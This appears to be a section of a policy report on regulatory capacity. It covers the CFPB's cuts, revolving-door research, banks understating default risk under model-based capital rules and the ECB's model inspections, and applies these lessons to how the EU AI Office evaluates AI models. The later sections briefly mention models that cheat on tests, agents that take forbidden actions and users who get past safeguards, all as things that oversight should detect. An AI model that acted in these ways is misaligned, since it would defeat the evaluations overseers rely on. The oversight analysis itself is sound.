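Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to protect people who use mortgages, credit cards and other financial products. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of asking Congress for it each year. Its director decides how much to request, up to a legal cap. The law also lets the bureau pay salaries comparable to the Federal Reserve's, which are higher than those at most government agencies.

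Many of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's early technologists built its own services, such as its website and public complaints database. In 2012 the bureau advertised two-year fellowships for designers and software developers. Technologists became more involved in supervision and enforcement under Rohit Chopra, who became director in 2021. Erie Meyer, the chief technologist, hired senior people from large technology companies and leading universities who could work with teams across the bureau, according to The Verge. They worked on subjects including chatbots in consumer finance.

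Many of these technologists had fixed-term appointments, which normally last one to four years, according to American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB*. Such appointments make specialists easier to remove. On 13 February 2025, soon after President Trump replaced Chopra, the bureau dismissed 99 fixed-term employees. Meyer, who had just resigned, said the dismissals covered all or nearly all of the technologists, according to Context's *Technologists among scores fired at consumer watchdog*.

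Courts soon ordered the bureau to take the dismissed employees back, and it had reinstated them all by 29 March. These dates come from *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the Federal Reserve OIG, which oversees both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB. Reinstatement protects fixed-term staff only until their appointments end, so leaders who don't want technologists can let the appointments expire.

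The bureau's special funding gave it less protection than its founders probably expected. On 9 February 2025, the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would decline its next quarterly payment, according to Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown Consumer Financial Protection Bureau CFPB* (2026). In July 2025, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by 46%, from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs, to 6.5%, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The inspector general's figures show that pay and benefits made up 88% of the bureau's spending between January 2025 and January 2026, so it could not absorb a cut of that size just by cancelling contracts.

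Courts protected the remaining funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Trump administration argued in late 2025 that the Federal Reserve could pay the bureau only from profits, which the Federal Reserve did not have. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, and that two other judges had reached similar decisions.

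Funding alone could not keep the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau working. In February 2025 its leaders ordered staff to stop work, which paused 80 investigations and 274 examinations. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid administrative leave, the equivalent of about 1,447 people on leave full-time. The bureau had also sent a termination notice to the contractor for its complaint database, and for 16 days consumers' complaints did not reach companies. Employees who might have noticed had been told not to work, so they discovered the problem only when they returned in March.

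GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* review of 1 December 2026 found that the CFPB's staff numbers fell by 679, or almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures. It also found that the bureau had started one new enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year previously. The bureau told GAO that the changes were meant to reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits of its authority. According to the inspector general, as of January 2026 the bureau had not restarted its programme for training and commissioning examiners, so it was not preparing replacements.

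More cuts may follow. GAO described a plan to eliminate 1,152 full-time posts, or 67% of the workforce, while the inspector general described the same plan as a reduction of 618 employees. Both figures would leave about 570 people if GAO counted from the roughly 1,720 posts of early 2025 and the inspector general from the smaller staff of March 2026. A court order still blocked the layoffs in July, when a judge paused part of the case until a new director took office or 4 January 2027, whichever came first. By August, Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, had become acting director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

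### Two explanations of the revolving door

Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for permanent director of the CFPB, has been both a deputy director of the agency and an executive at the bank Capital One (Heltman 2026, *CFPB director nomination hearing*). Critics of this revolving door between regulators and industry think it leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank may avoid offending it. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the US deposit insurance agency, wanted to ban regulators for life from working for institutions they had regulated.

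Other economists see the revolving door as a way to recruit and train skilled people. Because the job will increase later earnings, a regulator can attract people it could not otherwise afford. If banks value people who understand the rules, an ambitious examiner may want to show expertise by being strict.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used career histories to compare these explanations. They collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators and traced their job moves from 1988 to 2013. They also counted the most severe enforcement actions by each regulator in each state and year. If examiners were being lenient with banks in return for jobs, fewer of them should have moved to industry when enforcement was strict. Instead, more people left for industry during those periods, and even more joined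 the regulators.

These results fit the training explanation, but they don't rule out capture. Strict enforcement may make banks hire more compliance staff, including examiners who had been lenient. The totals also can't show whether a particular examiner favoured a future employer. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people who profit from understanding complicated rules may have a reason to make them too complicated. Cochrane (2014), an economist, observed that much of the paper concerns the business cycle rather than the politics. About 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, many of whose employees never examine a bank.

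The study's evidence on retention is more directly useful to a new regulator. Among people who started in banking regulation in 1988, 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. If people left at a constant rate, these figures imply that about 4% of the earlier group and 14% of the later one left each year. A regulator that hired the same number of people each year would eventually be less than a third as large at the higher departure rate as at the lower one. The real fall in retention may be smaller, because people may leave a short job from 1988 off their CVs.

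The most educated employees tended to leave soonest. Departures to industry also rose when the economy was growing, from an average of about 3.5% a year outside recessions in the 1990s to a peak of 5%. Regulators therefore tend to lose people during booms, when banks are often taking the greatest risks. AI regulators are trying to recruit during an exceptionally large AI boom. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that restricting moves to industry could make it even harder to attract and keep talented staff.

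Studies of individual officials give mixed results. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over accounting misstatements. Lawyers who later joined private law firms generally pursued their cases at least as aggressively as others did, which supports the training explanation, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. In an older study of US communications regulators, cited by Lucca and colleagues, commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more often in its favour during their final year, which supports the capture explanation.

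Research on pay also gives some support to the capture explanation. US rules restrict what senior federal employees with salaries above a threshold can do after leaving government. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) examined federal payroll records and found an unusually large number of salaries just below it. In agencies with broad regulatory powers, they estimated that about a third of the regulators near the threshold gave up roughly 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restrictions. These regulators also issued fewer rules, and the rules cost companies less to follow.

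The findings don't necessarily conflict, since a lawyer can build a reputation by winning cases while a rule-writer may gain more from pleasing industry. Evaluators of AI models are probably more like the lawyers, because finding a flaw that a company missed would impress other employers. But only a handful of companies build the leading AI models, while a US bank examiner can choose among thousands of banks, so capture is a greater danger for AI evaluators.

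### When expertise arrived and what protected it

The FSA and the SEC expanded their expertise after public failures, while the CFPB had technologists from its early years.

| | FSA and FCA | SEC | CFPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Northern Rock, 2007 | Madoff, 2008; flash crash, 2010 | The 2008 financial crisis, before the bureau existed |
| Expertise added | Specialists for the largest banks from 2008; later research on trading data | MIDAS, from 2013 | Technologists from the early years, with a larger role in enforcement after 2021 |
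| Source of money | Levy on supervised firms | Annual budget from Congress, offset by fees on the industry | Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap |
| Main weakness of the funding | The regulator can still assign its staff badly | Congress can refuse an increase | Congress can lower the cap, and the director can decline the money |

Warnings had little effect on the FSA and the SEC without a visible disaster. British authorities knew in 2004 that they were poorly prepared for a bank failure, and the SEC had received complaints about Madoff for years. The CFPB could hire technologists early partly because it was new and had no staff to retrain, and partly because Congress gave it money and freedom over pay while the financial crisis was still fresh. A new AI regulator has a similar opportunity when it is founded, and if it misses that chance, it may not get another until after a disaster.

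Levy funding lets a regulator grow quickly because it can bill firms for new specialists as soon as it needs them. This kind of funding has not been tested by a government as hostile as the one the CFPB faced. The CFPB's funding rule kept its budget out of annual negotiations in Congress, but could not protect the bureau from a new law or from its own leaders. Court orders stopped the mass layoffs, but hundreds of people still left voluntarily.

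Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide annual net income. The AI Act has no such fee for makers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office has to compete with the Commission's other work for money and staff.

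## What happened when supervisors checked banks' own risk models

Since 2007, large European banks have been able to use their own risk models to set their capital requirements, once a supervisor has approved the models. A bank saves money if its model shows low risk. An AI regulator that judges a company's evaluation of its own product is in much the same position as these bank supervisors, whose work is the closest precedent.

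Checking these models is part of prudential supervision, which is meant to ensure that banks can survive heavy losses. Conduct regulators deal instead with how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The FSA did both, and its failure over Northern Rock was prudential.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money from its shareholders and retained profits, which it can lose and still repay its depositors and lenders. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimum standards for capital. Under its 1988 agreement, banks sorted their assets into a few broad groups with fixed risk weights from 0 to 100%. A risky company loan needed as much capital as a safe one in the same group but earned more interest, so the rules encouraged banks to take risks. The Basel II agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks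 with approved internal models use their own risk estimates instead.

For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within the next year. Under the advanced version of the rules, it also estimates how much of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaults. Under the simpler version, it uses standard values for that loss, such as 45% on an unsecured loan. A formula in the rules converts these numbers into a risk weight, based roughly on the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The required capital is 8% × risk weight × loan amount.

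*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, gives figures for a typical German company loan. The calculation below applies them to an unsecured loan of €100 million.

| Estimated chance of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 million |
| 0.49% | 73% | €5.85 million |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 million |

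A bank that lowers its estimate from 0.49% to 0.38% needs €660,000 less capital for this loan. With €585 million of capital, it could make 100 such loans at the higher estimate and 112 at the lower one. The difference is hard to detect because it amounts to about one default a year among 1,000 borrowers.

Before German supervisors approved a risk model, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and supervisors then examined whether the model was suitable. After approval, the bank had to check the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them.

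### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Supervisors approved models for one group of loans at a time, so Behn and colleagues could compare two groups of company loans at the 45 German banks that had adopted internal models. Between 2008 and 2012, these banks used approved models for some loans, while others still had fixed risk weights. The banks estimated the probability of default for both groups, but only the estimates from approved models affected their capital requirements.

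The researchers used the German central bank's credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million, and checked whether each borrower defaulted within the following year. They had 237,985 yearly observations of loans under approved models and 59,000 of loans with fixed weights.

| | Approved models: predicted defaults | Approved models: actual defaults | Fixed weights: predicted defaults | Fixed weights: actual defaults |
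|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2008–2012 | 1.76% | 2.59% | 2.62% | 2.17% |

Banks predicted too few defaults in all five years for loans where the estimates affected their capital requirements. For other loans, their predictions were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. The recession might explain why banks underestimated defaults in general, but not why the same banks did so only for the first group.

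The borrowers in the two groups might have differed, so the researchers also looked at companies that had loans of both kinds from different banks. For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default was 22 to 29% lower when the estimate affected the bank's capital.

The gap was also widest among the loans banks rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimated default rate saves the most capital. Banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers in the safest quarter of loans would default, and 0.53% did. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

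It is less clear whether the banks knew their estimates were too low. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under approved models and 7.9% on the others, which suggests they recognised the higher risk. But the credit register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them, and could do so for only about 4% of observations. They don't accuse the banks of fraud. An honest bank's estimates could also be too low, because the bank with the most optimistic view of a company is likely to offer it the cheapest loan and win its business. The bias was concentrated in loans made after the new rules began, which fits either explanation.

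The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest, even though their predictions were too low overall. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have concluded that the approved models were better. An AI company's tests could similarly rank its models correctly by capability but understate what all of them can do.

Supervisors examined models one at a time, which made the bias harder to see. If a bank has 500 loans and predicts a default rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 2.6%, it expects 9 defaults and will typically have 13. The standard deviation from chance is about 3, so 13 defaults would not look suspicious. With 50,000 loans from many banks, the supervisor would expect 900 defaults and see about 1,300, with a standard deviation of only 30. This calculation overstates how independent defaults are, because a recession hits many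 borrowers at once, but pooling the data still makes the bias much easier to detect.

Behn and colleagues could not rule out that the banks had too much influence over their supervisors. They also doubt that more supervisors would solve the problem, because banks adapt to whatever measure determines their capital. Their 2025 review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, points to the advantages of simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets minimum capital relative to a bank's total assets. A bank can't lower that requirement by adjusting a risk estimate. But a leverage ratio treats safe and risky loans alike, the fault that Basel II was supposed to correct.

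### Different estimates for the same borrower

Large companies often borrow from several banks through a single syndicated loan. Each bank separately estimates the borrower's probability of default, so researchers can compare the estimates without waiting to see who defaults. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found differences of up to one percentage point across a bank's whole loan portfolio.

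Banks can also honestly disagree about risk. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links differences between banks' risk estimates to their models and access to private information, as well as to their incentives. But honest disagreement would not obviously lead the banks shortest of capital to give the lowest estimates.

Comparing banks' risk estimates shows which banks are unusually optimistic, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Supervisors need records of actual defaults to find that kind of mistake.

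### The ECB's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB) became the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and took over responsibility for models that national authorities had approved under different interpretations of the rules. A 2016 audit found that the ECB also had too few staff, according to EU Reporter. The auditors found that ECB employees led only 12% of on-site inspections of the banks it supervised, and that most members of 92% of inspection teams came from national authorities, according to Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight*.

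At the start of 2016, the ECB launched a project to inspect banks' most important internal models. It published the results in *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). Preparation took more than a year. Specialists from the ECB and national authorities wrote a guide to the rules, common inspection methods and standard data requests. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so the specialists chose those that covered a lot of lending or seemed to perform badly.

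Between spring 2017 and the end of 2019, teams carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks. An investigation took about 30 weeks on average, including 14 on site.

| What the model measured | Investigations | ECB and national staff per team | External staff per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on loans to households and smaller firms | 85 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Risk on loans to larger companies and banks | 76 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
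| Losses from changes in market prices | 31 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Losses if the other party to a trade fails to pay | 8 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

Across all 200 investigations, the average team had nearly nine people, about three of them external, mostly consultants. If all nine worked full-time, the on-site phase alone took about 120 person-weeks. Four teams of this size would occupy almost everyone in the AI Office's safety unit, which has about 40 people.

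The ECB thought it needed consultants because it had to continue its ordinary supervision of models during the project. An ECB or national official led every team, and on average at least half of a team's members were public employees. The exception was work on computer systems and data quality, which relied more on outsiders.

Consultancies may also want work from the banks they help to inspect. The ECB's contracts therefore required them to keep inspection teams separate from their other staff and to observe cooling-off periods before taking related work. ECB officials also checked for conflicting contracts before assigning a firm to an investigation. These measures make conflicts less likely, but a consultancy still has a commercial reason not to offend large banks. The banks paid for the project through the annual fees that fund the ECB's supervision.

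### Common methods and what they revealed

Many different teams carried out the 200 investigations, so a bank could easily have been treated more harshly or more leniently depending on who inspected it. The common methods reduced this risk. After each investigation, specialists, generally from the ECB or a different national authority, checked the draft report so that similar faults led to similar findings. Others compared reports across banks and sometimes added faults the original team had not raised. The bank could also comment on the report before the ECB made its decision.

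One common mistake shows why inspectors needed the underlying data. Banks have to estimate a long-run default rate by averaging the rates for individual years. In the ECB's illustration, a bank grows from 500 to 2,400 customers over seven years, while annual defaults rise from 25 to 55. The average of the seven annual rates is 3.1%. Some banks instead divided total defaults by the sum of the yearly customer numbers, which here gives 280/10,300, or 2.7%. This method gives more weight to the later years, when the bank had more customers and a lower default rate. An inspector with the annual figures could find the mistake in minutes, but someone who saw only the 2.7% figure would have no reason to question it.

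The choice of years can matter even more. In another of the ECB's invented examples, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005–2017 but 0.8% for 2013–2017, because the shorter period leaves out the financial crisis.

Inspectors made more than 5,800 findings, and the ECB classed about 30% of them as serious. The total is a poor measure of how many banks manipulated their models, because some findings reflected unclear guidance or earlier national interpretations of the rules. The ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models, but it restricted many of the models while the banks corrected the faults. For example, it might require a bank to multiply its estimated default rates by 1.1. By April 2021, the ECB had issued or was preparing 253 decisions, and 74% of them included at least one such restriction.

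The restrictions and the model changes approved during the project raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets multiplied by their risk weights) by an estimated €275 billion, or 12%. At the basic 8% requirement, this corresponds to €22 billion of extra capital. The main ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points per bank, with a median of 0.51.

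The 12% increase is much smaller than the 76% that Behn and colleagues calculated, but the two figures measure different things. Their German study covered unsecured company lending around the financial crisis and replaced every estimate with actual default rates. The ECB looked at many other kinds of risk several years later, and its figure leaves out the effect of corrections that banks still had to make.

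The prospect of an inspection led some banks to improve their models or withdraw requests for changes before inspectors arrived. Others decided to return to simpler methods. The evidence that the project made estimates more accurate is weaker. The ECB showed that banks' estimates of losses on some loans became more similar, but this was partly because it had imposed the same minimum on many of those estimates.

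The inspections also created more work. Even before the project began, the ECB and national authorities had too few inspectors to handle banks' requests for model approvals. Consultants and staff borrowed from other inspections eased the shortage for a while, but it worsened in 2020 and 2021, partly because banks needed approval for the models they had corrected. The ECB planned to add inspectors and use lighter reviews for less important models. A new regulator that budgets only for a first round of inspections is likely to face a similar shortage.

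Supervisors may also fail to act firmly on the faults they find. In 2023, EU auditors said the ECB's wider supervision of credit risk was too lenient towards the worst-performing banks and too slow in setting capital requirements, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023).

### Applying these methods to AI

The ECB found on-site investigations expensive but more effective than other methods at detecting weaknesses in models. An AI regulator could do the equivalent by reading a company's full test logs, rerunning its code and interviewing the people who ran the evaluation. Inspectors could then discover, for example, that the company had left out some successful runs. For some questions they might also need white-box access, the ability to see and alter everything in the model, including its weights.

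Comparison across firms needs more adjustment for AI, because several banks may assess the same borrower, but an AI company normally evaluates its own model. A regulator could run the same tests on every company's model and compare the results with the scores the companies reported. If one company's scores were consistently lower than the regulator's, inspectors would have a good reason to look at its methods, especially if the scores were just below a legal threshold. A single gap might reflect chance or a difference in elicitation, so the regulator would need results from several models or tests.

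Regulators can check predictions against outcomes for AI failures that happen often. A company could predict how often users will get past a model's safeguards, or how often an agent will take a forbidden action, and the regulator could compare the prediction with records of actual use. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. If a model created a 5% chance of a disaster each year, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten years passing without one, and companies replace their models much sooner than that.

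Bank supervisors have a milder form of this problem with loans to large companies and other banks, which rarely default. If a bank has 500 such borrowers and each has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in a year, it will see no defaults in about 60% of years. Inspectors made at least one serious finding about default or loss estimates in 96% of their investigations of these models. Where a bank lacked the data to support its loss estimates, the ECB often imposed a floor based on the standard values in the rules. The bank could keep using its model, but it could no longer reduce its capital requirement with an estimate that nobody could check.

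An AI regulator could similarly assume that a model has a dangerous ability until the company provides good evidence that it does not. This would give the company a reason to produce better tests, whereas at present it may benefit from weak ones. The ECB could use a number already in the banking rules, such as the 45% loss assumed on an unsecured loan, but an AI regulator would first have to decide which precautions to require by default. Companies would probably contest those precautions if the harm had never occurred.

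## Evaluations done in-house and under contract

Consultants supplied most of the outside staff on the ECB's inspection teams, but an ECB or national official led every team. The AI Office is also paying contractors to model risks and build tests under a programme worth €9.08 million, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. How much it gains from these contractors and experts depends partly on how much its own staff know.

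A contractor can supply a rare skill that an office needs only occasionally. Suppose an office needs a specialist in radiological weapons for 30 days a year. A contractor charging €1,500 a day would cost €45,000, while an employee might cost €150,000. At those rates, hiring would be cheaper only if the office needed the specialist for more than 100 days a year. A contractor may also be able to start within weeks, whereas the Commission takes months to recruit.

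In-house work is better for secrecy and continuity. Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons can contain information useful to an attacker, and each outside organisation that holds them could leak them. Employees who tested one model can rerun the tests on its successor, notice odd scores, and explain their method if the developer challenges the result a year later. A contractor may have moved its best people to another client by then.

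Even AISI buys some outside expertise. Contracts Finder (2024), a UK government procurement site, lists a contract worth £298,000 to £600,000 for threat modelling, or working out who might attack an AI system and how. The contract began on 11 November 2024, eight weeks after bidding closed, and ran until the end of March 2025. AISI could move this quickly because it used an existing purchasing system. It already had threat models and wanted a supplier to improve them, so its researchers could presumably judge the improvements.

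Some arrangements fall between employing evaluators and hiring a contractor. The AI Office can work with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own scientific service. The Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a paper the two bodies wrote together on how to learn enough about a model's risks without overburdening its developer. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. The centre could compete with industry for staff but would have no commercial interest in the results. The department would still need people who could tell the centre what to study.

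### Specifying and checking a test

An office without technical staff may not be able to tell a good bid from a bad one. For example, it might ask for a test of whether a model can break into a company's network and receive offers of €15,000 and €60,000. Both bidders promise to use recognised exercises and experienced testers, but the cheaper one would stop each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and the other at 50 million. An official who didn't know how much the lower cap understates a model's ability would probably choose the cheaper bid and get a falsely reassuring result.

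A competent buyer would specify in the contract the conditions that affect a score, such as the token cap and the treatment of cheating, and require the contractor to hand over the full logs and test code. The contract also has to allow these conditions to change, because a token cap that was generous at signing may be too low for the next model.

The office's staff can check the finished work by reading a sample of the transcripts. Suppose that a contractor's software has wrongly scored 5% of 350 runs. A reviewer who reads 20 transcripts chosen at random has a 64% chance of encountering at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reading 60 raises the chance to 95%. If each transcript takes half an hour, reading 60 takes 30 hours, compared with 175 for the full set. But the reviewer still has to recognise the error, such as a run scored as a success when the model cheated.

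The office can also test the contractor, but only if it has done an evaluation of its own. After evaluating an open-weight model thoroughly, its staff can ask the contractor to evaluate the same model without telling it their result. A much lower score would suggest that the contractor is poor at elicitation.

### The AI Office's tender

MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the opening of the AI Office's tender on 2 May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* values the tender at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Five cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software for testing agents. The table matches Capgemini and Technopolis Group to their lots by subject.

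| Lot | Subject | Main contractor | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | Capgemini | Wavestone, LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control over a model | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Unclear | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |
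| 6 | Platform for testing agents | Unclear | Unclear |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists similar tasks, in differing amounts, for the first five lots. Each contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model of how the harm could occur, along with specific scenarios and thresholds. It then builds new test tools that only the Commission will own and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a report template for assessing risks. On request, it carries out more complex work, such as uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Regular briefings cover new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

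The sixth contractor provides software, help with cloud computing and a method for running many kinds of tests on AI agents. This could save the other contractors from building their own set-ups and would make their results easier to compare.

One contractor may therefore help to set a threshold, build the test for it and run the test. An error in the risk model could go unnoticed through all three stages, because the people best placed to catch it made it. The Office's staff attend the workshops, where they can question the scenario and decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, but they need enough expertise to do this rather than just approve the contractor's draft.

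The tender is small for such a long list of tasks. Its €9.08 million over three years comes to about €3 million a year, less than one-twentieth of AISI's budget. An equal split would give each lot about €500,000 a year. At €150,000 per specialist, that would pay for roughly three full-time people per lot, or 20 in total, before any spending on computing or on participants in uplift studies. Lot 1 involves six organisations. The contractors could usefully supplement a safety unit of about 40 people but not replace it.

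Contracting was not especially fast either. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced the award of Lot 1 on 2 February 2026, nine months after the tender opened. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and its contract lasts three years. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the group's work as running from January 2026 to late 2028. Capgemini (2026), a large French consultancy, did not announce its selection for the work on cyberattacks until 5 November, eighteen months after the tender opened and three months after the Office gained its enforcement powers. The Office may have signed the contract some time before the announcement, but the delay affected work on cyberattacks, the danger behind the year's most prominent AI incidents.

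Capgemini will model the risks, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand. Its partners are Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory (Woollacott, 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). LNE's measurement experience should help with standard methods, but the team will also need people who can attack computer systems and bring out a model's full capabilities.

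SecureBio (2026) builds biological tests for AI models. Before it joined Lot 1, it had won a contract for similar evaluations from CAISI in the United States. For the AI Office, it will adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, compare models with human experts and build software for running the tests consistently.

Sharing a supplier saves both governments from paying to develop the same skills, and may make their results more comparable. But a mistake in SecureBio's methods could mislead both, and two similar results would then look like independent confirmation. Both governments also depend on the same small group of specialists, so if the AI Office and CAISSI wanted urgent tests of the same new model, one might have to wait.

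The contractors' announcements describe plans, so there is little public evidence yet of how good their work is. Outsiders may never see much of it, because the Commission wants to keep the new test tools private. This prevents companies from training models on the tests, but it also means that almost no one except the Office's own staff can judge whether the work was worth the money.

### Appointing experts to test a company's model

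When the Commission wants an outsider to carry out an official evaluation of a company's model, it has to follow Articles 3 and 4 of its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Article 4 gives the European Commission three ways to appoint someone:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest. It may use the call to create a standing list, and then pick experts from that list without another selection procedure.
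- It can directly appoint a member of the Scientific Panel.
- It can use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

Using a standing list or the Panel should be much faster than running another eighteen-month tender. But the Panel has only 60 members, and an individual professor may lack the computers and engineers for a full evaluation. An organisation on the standing list could supply both, if the Commission sets up the list before it needs an evaluation.

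Under Article 3, the Commission must judge an expert's independence by considering whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission, and any contracts between the expert and a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with providers that aren't under investigation count too, because an evaluator who depends on OpenAI's business could be biased when testing a Google model. The expert must make a declaration of interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

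The Commission must take a recent contract into account, but the contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Officials have to decide whether, say, a €5,000 training course matters as much as a €500,000 evaluation. The words "at least" also let them look back further than a year. This discretion is useful when few people have the right skills, but the company can dispute how officials use it.

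Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission has to assess their information security before appointing them. An evaluator who receives a model's weights would be an attractive target for thieves. The security assessment could rule out a small research group with good evaluators but only ordinary office computers, unless it can borrow a secure facility.

The company can object to an appointed expert if it gives reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, if security lapses, or if the company's objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This last standard is high, presumably to stop companies from delaying an evaluation by objecting to every expert in turn.

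### The shortage of independent evaluators

There doesn't seem to be a public count of qualified evaluators who have had no contract with an AI company in the past year. Attendance at the AI Office's workshops gives a rough idea of the size of the field. More than 70 organisations took part in its first workshop for evaluators in December 2024, according to the European Commission. The Office selected 20 organisations for a more specialised workshop in July 2026, and experts from 19 of them attended. Applicants could qualify through research on AI governance instead of testing experience, so some of the 20 may not run evaluations.

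If 20 organisations were qualified and half had worked for a provider in the previous 12 months, 10 would remain, or two for each of the tender's five risks if they were divided equally. The Office would have little choice if one of the two was busy or lacked adequate security.

The shortage is hard to avoid because evaluators often gain their experience by working with the companies. Testing a leading model before its release, or with its safeguards off, normally requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both published results from SecureBio's tests. This suggests that different developers often use the same specialists, though it doesn't establish that SecureBio had a contract with either company in the past year. A strict ban on company ties would exclude many of the people who know most about current models.

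A British procurement notice is another sign that there are few suppliers. On 2 October 2025, a UK buyer gave a contract to SaferAI, a French organisation that also works on Lot 1, after receiving a single bid. The reason given in the notice on Find a Tender for not holding a competition was that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could provide the services. Buyers sometimes have other motives for avoiding a competition, so this is weak evidence by itself.

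Large consultancies can increase the supply of evaluators, but they bring different conflicts of interest. Capgemini helps clients adopt AI, often using models from companies that the AI Office regulates. The Commission will have to examine ties across a very large firm whose testers may not know what their colleagues are selling.

### Skilled person reviews and the EDPB's pool

British financial regulators have used outside experts for much longer. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them order a skilled person review of a firm they supervise. The firm usually proposes and pays the reviewer, and the regulator must approve the choice. Since 2013, the regulator has also been able to appoint the reviewer itself and recover the cost from the firm. The FCA has ordered several dozen reviews in a typical year since then, and a large one can cost the firm millions of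 pounds.

The regulator can therefore obtain a detailed investigation without funding or staffing it. It also sets the scope of the review, which the firm would otherwise have a strong reason to narrow. But the reviewers, like the ECB's consultants, may hope for other work from banks, and the firm may see itself as the client because it pays. Firms complain about the cost, especially when a review expands after it has started.

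Reviews can also be slow. In January 2014, the FCA commissioned the consultancy Promontory to examine how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory delivered its final report 32 months later, in September 2016. The delay mattered less than it would in AI, because the review concerned events that had already happened.

Through the EDPB's Support Pool of Experts, national data protection authorities can ask for outside help that few of them could afford alone. The EDPB selects and pays the experts. It called for applicants in February 2022. Single specialists have often carried out the projects, which include a tool for auditing websites, a checklist for auditing AI systems and, in April 2025, guidance on privacy risks in large language models.

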